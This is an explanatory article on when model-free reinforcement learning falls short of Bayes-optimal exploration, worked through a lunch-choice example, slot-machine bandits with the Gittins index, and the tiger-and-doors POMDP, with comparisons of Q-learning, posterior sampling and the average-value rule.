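# When model-free reinforcement learning is not Bayes-optimal: cases in which the best action depends on belief

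## Acting in an environment one does not know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or an online shop that suggests products, can learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that measures how good the immediate result was, and then acts again in the situation that results. It aims for a large total reward over time. In most problems of interest, the agent does not know at the start how its environment works and has to learn this while its rewards already count toward the total.

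An action can be worth taking because it may lead to reward or because it may reveal something that improves later choices. An agent that weighs both correctly, given its prior beliefs, follows a Bayes-optimal policy. Many of the most widely used learning algorithms are model-free, and their estimates of an action's value usually leave out what the action may reveal. This often does little harm, but it does a great deal when reaching a good result requires taking an action that is useful only for the information it provides.

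### Rewards, policies and Q-values

Suppose someone starts work in a new office and needs lunch every day. She knows the canteen from earlier visits, and a meal there is always worth 6 points of enjoyment. She has never tried the café across the street. She thinks there is a four in five chance that it is poor (2 points every time) and a one in five chance that it is excellent (10 points every time). Where should she eat on the first day?

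The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that gives the reward r, which may be random. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In the lunch problem, the state could include the weather and the length of the break. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat every day as alike, so there is one state with two actions, and only the café's reward is uncertain.

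A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore interpret γ as an interest rate or as the probability of living another step. With γ = 0.9, eating in the canteen forever has a return of 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

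The Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking a in s and then following a given policy, usually the best one. If the office worker knew the café was excellent, its Q-value would be 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, and the canteen's would be 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, since she would go to the café from tomorrow on. If she knew the café was poor, its Q-value would be 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56, and the canteen's would be 60. With the right Q-values for her environment, she only has to pick the action with the highest one.

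### Learning the values from experience

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers without any description of the environment. The agent keeps one estimate for each pair of state and action. Whenever it has taken a in s, received r and arrived in s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate from this single step and the agent's previous estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the previous estimate. Kaelbling and colleagues report that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α decreases at a suitable rate.

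An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try the others, so it needs some rule for exploring to meet the condition that it try everything. The most common is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes that action but with a small probability ε chooses at random. Kaelbling and colleagues object that such an agent is as likely to experiment with a clearly hopeless alternative as with a promising one.

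Q-learning is model-free, meaning it learns values directly and never estimates the transition or reward function. A model-based learner estimates those functions first and computes a policy from them. Learning a model can reduce the experience needed. In a grid world of 3,277 states, Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge, while Dyna, which also learns a model and trains on experience simulated from it, took 62,000 steps but about six times as much computation.

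A model does not by itself make an agent value information, though. Dearden, Friedman and Andre, in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (2013, first published in 1999), observed that virtually all model-based methods of the time kept a single best guess of the environment and ignored how uncertain it was. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), describe how an agent that ignores this uncertainty by planning on the average of its beliefs may never try a good option that looked bad at first. Even if the agent updates its beliefs and replans after acting, nothing in the procedure sends it to that option.

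### Beliefs and the Bellman equation over histories

The Bayesian approach keeps the uncertainty and calculates with it. Before acting, the agent assigns a probability p(M) to each environment M that it thinks possible; this is its prior. As it acts it accumulates a history h of states, actions and rewards, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M)

The agent's belief at any moment is its posterior. In the lunch problem, the belief is one number, the probability that the café is excellent. It starts at 0.2, stays there however many times the agent eats at the canteen, and becomes 1 or 0 after one visit to the café.

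From the belief follows a prediction of what the next action will bring. The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all the candidate environments, each weighted by its present probability:

p(r, s′ | h, a) = Σ p(M | h) p(r, s′ | s, a, M), summed over M

With this in hand, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, write the condition that the best Q-values must satisfy when the agent does not know its environment. It is the Bellman equation (the recursive relation behind Q-learning too) with histories in the place of states:

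Q(h,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(h′,a′) ]

Here h′ is the old history extended by a, r and s′, and the expectation runs over the posterior predictive distribution. Since h′ contains the new reward, the best next action a′ can differ from one outcome to another, and in this way the equation prices information. For a first lunch at the café it gives

0.2 × (10 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.8 × (2 + 0.9 × 60) = 64.8

because she will stay if the food is excellent and return to the canteen if it is not. Going to the canteen today and trying the café tomorrow is worth 6 + 0.9 × 64.8 = 64.32, and never trying it is worth 60. So she should cross the street on the first day, although she expects a worse lunch there (3.6 points against 6).

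Learning accounts for 7.2 of the 64.8 points. If she went to the café once and then went back to the canteen whatever she found, the return would be 3.6 + 0.9 × 60 = 57.6, which is less than the canteen's 60. The remaining 7.2 points are the value of information, and they all come from the one case in five in which the visit changes where she eats afterwards. Dearden and colleagues build their method on the observation that knowledge adds nothing to future reward if it leaves the policy unchanged.

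### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

The equation over histories has the same form as the equation for an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the state is now s together with the history, or with the belief that summarizes the history. This enlarged problem is called the Bayes-adaptive decision process. Uncertainty about the environment becomes chance in the transitions. For example, from the state "café untried", a café lunch leads to "café known to be excellent" with probability 0.2 and to "café known to be poor" with probability 0.8. Van Hee (1978) credits Richard Bellman with noticing that the transformed problem has a completely known transition law, so the methods for known environments apply to it.

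The idea predates most of reinforcement learning. In 1959, Bellman and Robert Kalaba combined the physical state with a summary of past experience and called the pair a "hyperstate", a term Duff and Barto adopt. Martin developed the theory in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), and Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), gave the process the form researchers now cite. Partially observable problems, in which the agent cannot see the state itself, have the same structure, with a belief over hidden states.

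The enlarged problem is hard to solve exactly. When any state can follow any other, the number of hyperstates that an agent can reach after t steps is the number of physical states raised to the power t (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*). With ten states and ten steps, that is ten billion. Van Hee reports that Martin's examples, with two states and two actions, were already very time-consuming, and that other researchers of the period considered a problem with four states and two actions moderate in size. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. Posterior sampling, for example, draws one environment from the belief and acts as if it were the true one.

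### Three yardsticks

Writers on learning agents use "optimal" for three different things, and the lunch problem separates them.

The most demanding standard is the best policy for the true environment, which is to always choose the café if it is excellent and always choose the canteen if it is poor. Averaged over her prior, this policy is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, but she cannot follow it because she does not know which case she is in. Van Hee notes that a single strategy does best for every possible value of the unknown quantity only in trivial situations. Otherwise, one has to decide how to trade off the cases, and the Bayesian answer is to weight them by the prior.

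A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return under that weighting. Here its expected return is 64.8, which is 3.2 points below 68 because in four cases out of five she loses 4 points to one disappointing lunch. A different policy may be Bayes-optimal under another prior, so calling a policy Bayes-optimal means little without stating the prior.

Other policies become optimal in the limit. Q-learning's convergence theorem guarantees that its estimates eventually become correct, but not how much reward the agent loses along the way. A worker who eats thirty lunches in the canteen before trying the café also ends up at the better place, with an expected return of 60.2. Kaelbling and colleagues call guarantees of eventual optimality "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". Duff and Barto similarly complain that many exploration methods seem to aim at a practical substitute for trying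 everything infinitely often rather than at the best use of information.

| Rule | Expected return (γ = 0.9) | Where she eats in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | 68 | The better place |
| Bayes-optimal: café on day one, then the better place | 64.8 | The better place |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 throughout | 61.0 | The better place, except one day in twenty |
| Canteen for thirty days, then café once, then the better place | 60.2 | The better place |
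| Always the canteen | 60 | The canteen, even if the café is excellent |

The Q-learning row assumes a learning rate of 1, a starting estimate of 60 for the canteen and a starting estimate of 0 for the café. She chooses at random one day in ten and picks the café half of those times, so she waits twenty days on average for her first visit.

A Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best policy. Trying the café gives the worker 2.4 fewer points today on average, and with probability 0.2 it gives her 4 extra points on every later day. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75. A worker with a lower γ, perhaps because she may soon change jobs, should never cross the street, so she will not find out whether the café is excellent. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar in the same position. It hatches on a weed that reliably feeds it, and it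 can use energy to inspect a neighbouring bush that has more food one time in ten. If γ is low enough, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays on the weed.

The conflict arises only if early rewards matter, because a finite number of bad lunches does not change the long-run average reward. Van Hee cites work from the 1970s that constructs strategies that need no prior and whose long-run average is at least as high as any other strategy's in every possible environment.

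### Every learning algorithm is already a policy over histories

A Q-learner, like a Bayes-optimal agent, takes its history into account. Its estimates change with experience, so its choice on the fortieth day depends on the previous thirty-nine lunches. Lidayan and colleagues treat any reinforcement learning algorithm as a policy for the Bayes-adaptive process, a rule that maps histories to actions, usually through a lossy memory such as a table of estimates. Each algorithm therefore has an expected return under a prior, and one can compare it with the best possible return, as in the table above.

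The Q-learner's estimates may not include the value of what an action will teach it. They converge towards the values of actions in the true environment for an agent that already knows how to act there, and information is worth nothing to such an agent. Lidayan and colleagues argue that, during learning, Q-learning and many other algorithms behave roughly as if their beliefs were fixed, valuing an action as though they would keep the same policy whatever they learned from it. A Bayes-optimal algorithm has to "plan through its own learning". Their argument models how Q-learning and similar algorithms exploit what they have learned. It leaves out exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy, which do send the agent to the café but leave its estimate of the café low until it visits.

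Designers often supply something like the missing credit by setting the starting estimates high, so that untried actions look attractive, but this does not guarantee Bayes-optimal behaviour. If the café's estimate starts at the Bayes-optimal figure of 64.8 and the canteen's at 60, with a learning rate of 1, the agent goes to the café on the first day, as it should. If the food is poor, the update gives 2 + 0.9 × 64.8 = 60.32, which is still above 60, so the agent goes back for a second poor lunch that a Bayes-optimal agent would have skipped. This happens because the table has only one entry for the café, used both before and after the first visit. The equation over histories has separate values of 64.8 for an untried café and 56 for one known to be poor. A model-free learner can keep these values separate too, and Fellows and colleagues prove that one which estimates Q(h,a) over histories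 can be Bayes-optimal.

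## A slot machine with an unknown payout

The office worker learned everything she needed to know from one visit to the café, but a player learns much less from one pull of a slot machine. This makes a small gambling problem a better example of how belief affects the best action. Suppose a player faces two machines. She knows that the first pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. The second is new to her and also pays 1 or nothing, but she considers every probability of paying between 0 and 1 equally likely. Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after an old nickname for slot machines, and call each machine an arm.

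With this uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives an expected payout of (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) per pull after w wins and l losses on the new machine. The player's estimate starts at 1/2, and her first pull raises it to 2/3 if she wins or lowers it to 1/3 if she loses.

### Two pulls

If she has one pull left, the known machine is better, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. If she has two, she can use the first to test the new machine, stay there after a win and go to the known machine after a loss:

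0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

Two pulls on the known machine are worth 1.10, and trying the new one first is worth slightly more, 1.108, so she should try it. She gives up 0.05 on the first pull, but half the time her second pull is then worth 2/3 instead of 0.55, which adds 0.058 on average. Playing the known machine first and the new one second is worth only 1.05, because she can no longer use the result of the test.

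The margin grows with a third pull. If she tries the new machine first and wins, her last two pulls are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 1.35. If she loses, she plays the known machine twice, which is worth 1.10. Trying the new machine first is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725, against 1.65 for playing the known machine all three times.

Now suppose that she has two pulls left but has already played the new machine twice, winning once and losing once. She again expects it to pay 0.5, but she is more confident in this estimate, so another win would raise it only to 0.6. Playing the new machine next gives an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.075. Playing the other machine twice gives 1.1, so she should do that instead.

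| Record on the new machine | Expected payout | Pulls left | New machine first | Known machine throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 1.108 | 1.10 |
| One win, one loss | 0.5 | 2 | 1.075 | 1.10 |
| None | 0.5 | 3 | 1.725 | 1.65 |

The machines and the new machine's expected payout are the same in every row. The problem has a single physical state, yet the best action changes. Adding the number of pulls left to the learner's description of the state would not be enough to determine the best action, because the two rows with two pulls left differ only in what the player has seen.

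### What a greedy learner loses

A model-free learner might keep one estimate per machine, start at the prior means (0.55 for the known machine and 0.5 for the new one), and always pull the machine with the higher estimate. There is only one state, so the future term in the Q-learning update is the same for both machines, and only the average payouts affect the ranking. The learner pulls the known machine and gets no data on the new one, so its estimate for the new machine stays at 0.5 and it never tries that machine.

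This assumes the learner keeps its estimate for the known machine fixed at the correct value. If it updated that estimate after each win or loss, a few losses could push the estimate below 0.5, and the learner would then try the new machine by accident.

In the long run, the greedy learner earns about 0.10 less per pull than a very patient Bayes-optimal player (one with γ close to 1). The new machine is better than the known one with probability 0.45, and in those cases it pays 0.775 on average. A player who always ended up at the better machine would therefore earn an average of 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.775 = 0.651 per pull. The patient player comes close to this because testing takes up a negligible share of a long future, while the greedy learner earns 0.55 forever.

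A model-based agent that plans on the average of its beliefs makes the same choice. More generally, according to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), a player who always picks the arm with the best record so far has, in most settings, a positive probability of getting stuck on an inferior arm, because pulling one arm gives no information about the others.

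They trace the usual remedy to Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 proposed departing from the greedy choice at times fixed in advance. Epsilon-greedy exploration does so at random times instead. With ε = 0.1, the learner pulls the new machine at least one time in twenty on average, so an estimate that averages all its results approaches the true payout. The learner then plays the better machine on about nineteen pulls out of twenty and earns about 0.639 per pull, which recovers most of the loss. Shrinking ε slowly towards zero can recover the rest.

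Epsilon-greedy tests the new machine with the same probability whether the player has a thousand pulls left or one, and whether she has tried it twice or two thousand times. With two pulls left and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner that updates to the posterior mean earns 1.098 on average, less than the 1.10 earned by a learner that never explores. The epsilon-greedy learner tests too rarely on the first pull, when a test is worthwhile, and still tests on the last, when a test cannot help.

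### The Gittins index

With many machines, the equation over beliefs becomes hard to solve because the state has to include every machine's record. In the 1970s, John Gittins proved that, for a large class of these problems, the player can act optimally by computing one number for each machine from that machine's record alone and pulling the machine with the highest number.

Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* defines a machine's index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of pulls that any stopping rule achieves. A stopping rule determines when to stop playing the machine, and the ratio covers only the pulls up to that point.

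For the new machine with γ = 0.9, stopping after one pull gives 0.5, the expected payout. Playing until the first loss gives 1.732 / 2.558 = 0.677, because the player stays longer on good machines. Under the best rule, which gives 0.703, the player also continues after a loss that follows two straight wins.

The index is the payout of a known machine at which the player would not care which of the two she pulled first. With γ = 0.9, she should try the new machine even if the known one pays a sure 0.70 per pull. The index exceeds the new machine's expected payout by 0.20 only because she can learn from her pulls and switch to the known machine. One loss lowers the index to 0.500. If the known machine pays 0.45, a greedy learner would also start with the new machine, but it would switch after one loss, when its estimate falls to 1/3, while the Bayes-optimal player would pull the new machine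 again.

Because the index includes the value of learning, a machine with a worse record can have a higher index. In Weber's table for γ = 0.9, a drug with one success and two failures has an index of 0.5163, and a drug with five successes and six failures has 0.5156. From a uniform prior, their expected success rates are 0.40 and 0.46, but the doctor should still give the next patient the less tested drug.

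Why is it enough to look at each machine separately? Weber gives a short proof in terms of fees. Imagine that the casino charges a fee for each pull, set for each machine at the highest level at which playing is still worthwhile. If the machine then disappoints, so that the player would rather quit, the casino lowers that machine's fee just enough to keep her playing. The proof has three steps:

- No strategy makes an expected profit against these fees, so the expected reward of any strategy is at most the expected fees it pays.
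- The fees on each machine can only fall, and playing one machine does not affect the fees on another. The player therefore pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the machine with the highest current fee, which is the one with the highest index.
- A player who does this breaks even exactly. Her reward equals the largest total of fees that anyone could pay, so no strategy can earn more.

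The argument holds only if the machines are independent, unplayed machines don't change, and play continues forever with a constant discount factor. With a fixed number of pulls, as in the two-pull problem, playing the machine with the highest index is not always optimal.

When the theorem holds, a machine's index depends only on γ and the player's belief about that machine. If the machines pay 1 or nothing, the player can store this belief as two counts per machine, the number of wins and the number of losses. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that these counts suffice for the optimal policy. They found that recurrent networks trained on many such bandits learned to play almost exactly as well as a player who follows the index.

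### Settling for good on the worse machine

The impatient office worker never learns whether the café is excellent, because she never tries it. A Bayes-optimal player can also try the better machine and then give it up for good. For the original pair with γ = 0.9, the new machine's index starts at 0.703, so the player tries it. If she loses, the index drops to 0.500, below the known machine's 0.55, and she switches to the known machine. The probability that the new machine is better and she abandons it after one pull is 0.101. She can also abandon it after a longer run of bad luck, so the total probability of giving up the better machine is higher.

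She also never goes back to the unknown machine. She learns nothing from pulling the known machine, so her belief doesn't change and the known machine remains the better choice. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that one pull on the known machine should always be followed by another, for a broad class of ways of weighting later rewards, including constant discounting and a fixed number of equally weighted pulls.

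The result has a history in economics. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know the demand for a product and chooses among a finite number of prices. Even a seller who experiments optimally has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Rothschild called this "incomplete learning". Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to more general sets of actions and found that complete learning is optimal in some cases but not in others. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, studied a general bandit model in which the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy and discounting future rewards leads to incomplete learning.

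### Heuristics against the exact optimum

Because exact solutions take so much computation, many researchers have studied simpler rules that reward information directly. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compared one family of these rules with the exact optimum on bandits small enough to solve. The player tosses one of two coins and wins 1 on a success. The world is in one of two states, and she knows each coin's success probability in each state but not which state the world is in. Her belief is therefore a single number, the probability that the world is in the first state.

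In the symmetric version, one coin pays with probability θ and the other with 1 − θ, and she does not know which is which. Greedy play is optimal because a win on one coin is the same evidence as a loss on the other, so both are equally informative and she gains nothing by choosing the one that looks worse. She still needs her belief to know which coin looks better, but she does not need to estimate the value of information. Her regret, the expected shortfall against a player who knows the state, stays bounded however patient she is. As her patience grows, it approaches 1/(2(2θ − 1)), which is 1.25 wins for θ = 0.7 and 5 wins for θ = 0.55.

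Replacing one of the coins with a fair one changes this. The fair coin pays 0.5 on average in both states, so tossing it gives no information, while the other pays θ or 1 − θ. The optimal player now keeps tossing the uncertain coin even when she thinks it is probably the worse choice. By exact calculation for θ = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, she continues until the probability that the coin is good falls below about 4%, whereas a greedy player stops at 50%. If she starts at 50%, she quits once losses outnumber wins by four, which happens about 3% of the time when the coin is good. Regret no longer levels off but grows with the logarithm of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

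Hirling and colleagues tested information-directed sampling, a family of rules that compare the expected loss on the next toss with the expected reduction in uncertainty about the state. A parameter α sets the balance. Play is greedy at α = 1, and lower values give more weight to information. On the symmetric coins, every version matches the optimum because the information term is the same for both coins. With the fair coin, the tested versions stop tossing the uncertain coin too early. The version with α = 0 comes closer to the optimum than the standard α = 1/2, and its regret grows at the same logarithmic rate as the optimal player's.

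Between these two extremes, when both coins are informative but one is more so, α = 0 does better than α = 1/2 for most combinations of payouts. It is still too greedy for some combinations and explores too much for others, and no single value of α is best for all of them. Hirling and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that the rule considers only the loss and the information from the next toss. In the Bellman equation, the value of information also depends on what the player will do with it and how long she can use it, and a measure of reduced uncertainty does not include these factors.

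## The tiger behind one of two doors

A player may win money while testing a new slot machine, but in other problems an agent can learn what it needs only by taking an action that never earns a reward. The standard small example is the tiger problem, which *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) credits to a 1994 paper by Cassandra and colleagues. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process.

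*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling et al., 1998) gives the fullest early account of this problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agent receives 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. Whenever the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and play continues.

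The agent's belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. The doors are otherwise alike, so it is enough to track the agent's confidence p, the probability of the more likely side. Confidence starts at 0.5. Hearing the tiger on one side multiplies the odds for that side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and hearing it on the other side divides them by the same factor. Confidence therefore depends only on the lead, the number of times the agent has heard the tiger on one side minus the number on the other. A lead of one gives a confidence of 0.85, two gives 0.970, and three gives 0.995.

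### How long to listen

If the agent has only one decision to make, opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, and listening has a reward of −1. Opening the safer door has an expected reward of 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the tiger is not behind it, so this is better than listening only if p is above 0.9.

Kaelbling et al. show that with two decisions left, the agent should listen first, however confident it is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, the agent's confidence would return to 0.5, and it would spend its last decision listening. Listening first and then opening a door if it is confident enough does at least as well.

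In a long game with discounting, the best plan is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times behind one door than behind the other, then open the other door. An agent can follow this plan with a small counter, without computing probabilities. If hearing is right only 65% of the time, this lead has to reach five, so the counter must be larger. For any accuracy of hearing between 0.5 and 1, *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the optimal policy as listening until the belief passes a threshold that depends on the length of the game.

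### A tiger that stays where it is

Fellows and colleagues use a version in which the tiger never moves, so the agent is in one of two environments, equally likely at the start, and doesn't know which. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10 in gold, opening the tiger's door gives −500, and listening gives −1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Play continues after the agent opens a door, and the gold is there again on the next step. Opening either door reveals where the tiger is, so the agent can then collect 10 on every step.

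They give the probability of hearing the tiger on the correct side as 0.85 and on the wrong side as 0.1. These do not add up to one, so the calculations below use 0.85 and 0.15, as in the original problem.

An agent that knows where the gold is has a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. An agent that opens the tiger's door first gets −500 + 0.9 × 100 = −410. With confidence p, opening the safer door is therefore worth

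100p − 410(1 − p) = 510p − 410

At the start this is −155. Listening forever is much better, at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The agent does better still if it uses what it hears, and its return then depends on how large a lead it waits for before opening a door.

| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Confidence at that point | Average number of times it listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −155 |
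| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 61.9 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 | 51.7 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is to wait for a lead of two. To get its return, write V₀ for the value at a lead of zero and V₁ for the value at a lead of one. Opening at a lead of two is worth 84.6, and the second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. This gives two equations:

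V₀ = −1 + 0.9 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.9 (0.745 × 84.6 + 0.255 V₀)

The solution is V₀ = 61.9 and V₁ = 69.9.

At a lead of two, the agent does better to open a door than to listen for a third sound in the same direction. Hearing the tiger once more would raise its best expected return from 84.6 to 92.5 on average, a gain of 7.9. But listening lowers the return by 1, and delaying everything that follows by one step lowers it by another 9.3.

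Calculating the value of listening requires planning several steps ahead. If the agent listened once and then opened a door at random, listening would be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−155) = −140.5. It is worth 61.9 only if the agent later uses what it hears. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) discusses how this affects POMCP, a planner that estimates values by simulating many possible sequences of play. With unlimited time, POMCP finds the correct values. In practice, it often runs fewer simulations of actions that gather information, because those actions delay the reward and POMCP must try a specific sequence of later actions before it finds that listening is worthwhile.

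### Drawing one environment from the belief

Posterior sampling is one of the most popular ways to avoid planning over beliefs. The agent draws one environment from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one until the next draw. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) attributes the reinforcement learning version to Strens (2000). The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

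In the tiger problem, the agent draws either "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right". In both cases the best action is to open the other door, so the agent opens a door at once, and it finds the tiger half of the time. Its expected return is −155.

If listening were free and always accurate, listening once would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The agent would still open a door at random, because listening is not the best action in either environment.

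Posterior sampling looks much better when judged by its number of mistakes instead of its total reward. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach* proves that a related algorithm takes near-optimal actions on all but a small number of trials, with high probability. In this game, posterior sampling makes at most one mistake, because opening the first door reveals where the tiger is. Limiting the number of mistakes also usefully limits the loss when one pull of a slot machine gives a reward of at most 1, but in this game a single mistake loses 510 points.

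An ordinary tabular Q-learner does no better at the start. The tiger never moves during the learner's lifetime, so the learner cannot find out which sound goes with which position until it has opened a door, and by then it already knows where the tiger is. By symmetry, the first door it opens hides the tiger half of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent does better only because its prior already specifies how sounds relate to positions.

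### Averaging the values

The average-value rule uses the whole belief. For each candidate environment, the agent computes the Q-values it would have if it knew that environment to be the true one. It then averages them under its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

Q̄(h,a) = Σ p(M | h) Q*(s,a,M), summed over M

Q*(s,a,M) is the Q-value of action a in state s for an agent that knows it is in M and acts optimally afterwards. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced the rule, which researchers on partially observable problems call QMDP. Fellows and colleagues call it QBRL when the unknown quantity is the environment itself.

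The future term in each Q* is computed for an agent that knows the true state. The rule therefore scores every action as though all uncertainty would vanish after the next step. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls this a strong, crude assumption and says that any reduction in uncertainty under the rule is "merely incidental".

An agent that follows this rule listens more than the Bayes-optimal agent. In either environment, an agent that knew where the gold was and listened once before opening the door would get −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, so the rule gives listening a value of 89. It gives opening the safer door a value of 510p − 410, which is −155 at the start. The agent therefore opens a door only when p is above 499/510, or about 0.978. A lead of two gives a p of only 0.970, so the agent waits for a lead of three and earns 59.9.

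The agent listens because the rule assumes it will know where the tiger is on the next step anyway, so the best action now is the one with the smallest penalty. Listening has a penalty of 1, while opening a door at random has an average penalty of 245. The calculation doesn't include the information the agent gets from the sound. The sound still updates the agent's belief, and after a few steps the agent is confident enough to open a door.

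### Freezing the belief

Frozen-belief planning makes the opposite assumption, that the agent will never learn anything more. The agent plans on the average of its current beliefs, takes the first action of that plan, then updates its posterior and plans again. Fellows and colleagues call this approach myopic.

With a frozen belief, the expected reward on every step is 510p − 500 for opening the safer door and −1 for listening. At the start, these rewards are −245 and −1, so the agent listens. It opens a door when 510p − 500 is more than −1, which again requires p to be above 499/510. Frozen-belief planning and the average-value rule therefore choose the same actions throughout this game, and both have a return of 59.9.

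The average-value rule and frozen-belief planning rank the actions the same way because no action here changes what the agent can physically do next. Within each method, every action's score includes the same future term, so only the immediate expected rewards affect the ranking. But at the start, the average-value rule scores listening at 89, and frozen-belief planning scores it at −10, the value of listening forever. The true value is 61.9.

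Both methods wait one step too long because they don't account for the information gained by opening a door. At a lead of two, opening the safer door gives an average reward of −5.4, which is worse than the −1 for listening. But it also reveals where the gold is, which the agent can use on every later step.

In the original game, the average-value rule can instead open a door too early. The tiger moves whenever a door opens, which destroys the information gained by listening, and the rule doesn't account for this either. It opens a door as soon as p is above 0.9. If hearing is 85% accurate, that happens at a lead of two, and the rule matches the optimal plan. If hearing is 65% accurate, the rule opens a door at a lead of four, where p is 0.92, but the optimal plan waits for a lead of five.

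Fellows and colleagues say that model-free Bayesian learners usually end up approximating one of these two methods. They put learners that fit a single function Q(s,a) to the average of their beliefs in the frozen-belief group, including networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units) to represent uncertainty. They put BootDQN+Prior, a deep variant of Q-learning that chooses its actions by posterior sampling, in the average-value group.

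Some methods keep the frozen belief and try to make up for what it leaves out. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe one of them, Kolter and Ng's (2009) Bayesian Exploration Bonus, which plans without updating the posterior but adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks with experience. It is guaranteed to perform close to the Bayes-optimal policy after a small number of samples.

### Adding an action that does nothing

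Suppose the agent can also wait, which gives zero reward and no information and leaves the tiger where it is. A Bayes-optimal agent never waits, because waiting one step and then playing optimally is worth only 0.9 × 61.9 = 55.8. It listens as before, and its expected return stays at 61.9.

The average-value rule values waiting at 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, one point more than listening, so the agent waits. It hears nothing, so its belief stays at 0.5 and it waits again on every later step. Under frozen-belief planning, the reward per step is 0 for waiting and −1 for listening, so that agent also waits forever, and both agents get a total reward of 0.

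| Method | Expected return | With the free action "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | 100 | 100 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Average-value rule | 59.9 | 0 |
| Frozen-belief planning | 59.9 | 0 |
| Always listening | −10 | −10 |
| Posterior sampling | −155 | −155 |

Adding the option to wait removes almost all the reward the two methods earned, even though waiting gives the agent nothing it could use. Without that option, they did well only because listening, the action with the smallest penalty, happened to be informative. If waiting carried a penalty of 2 instead, they would go back to listening and earn 59.9 again.

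Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) use the tiger problem in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* to argue that the average-value rule and similar methods are unsuitable when an agent has to gather information. In their version, opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that such methods would never listen, because listening is not part of the best policy when the tiger's position is known.

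Their formula for the average-value rule does not support this. It gives 50 for opening a door and 99 for listening, so the agent listens. This is the right choice, because with perfect hearing one step removes the uncertainty. Their conclusion is correct for agents that only take actions that are best in some environment, such as posterior sampling, or a network trained to imitate an expert who can see the tiger. It would also be correct for the average-value rule if the agent could wait without penalty, since waiting would score 100, more than listening.

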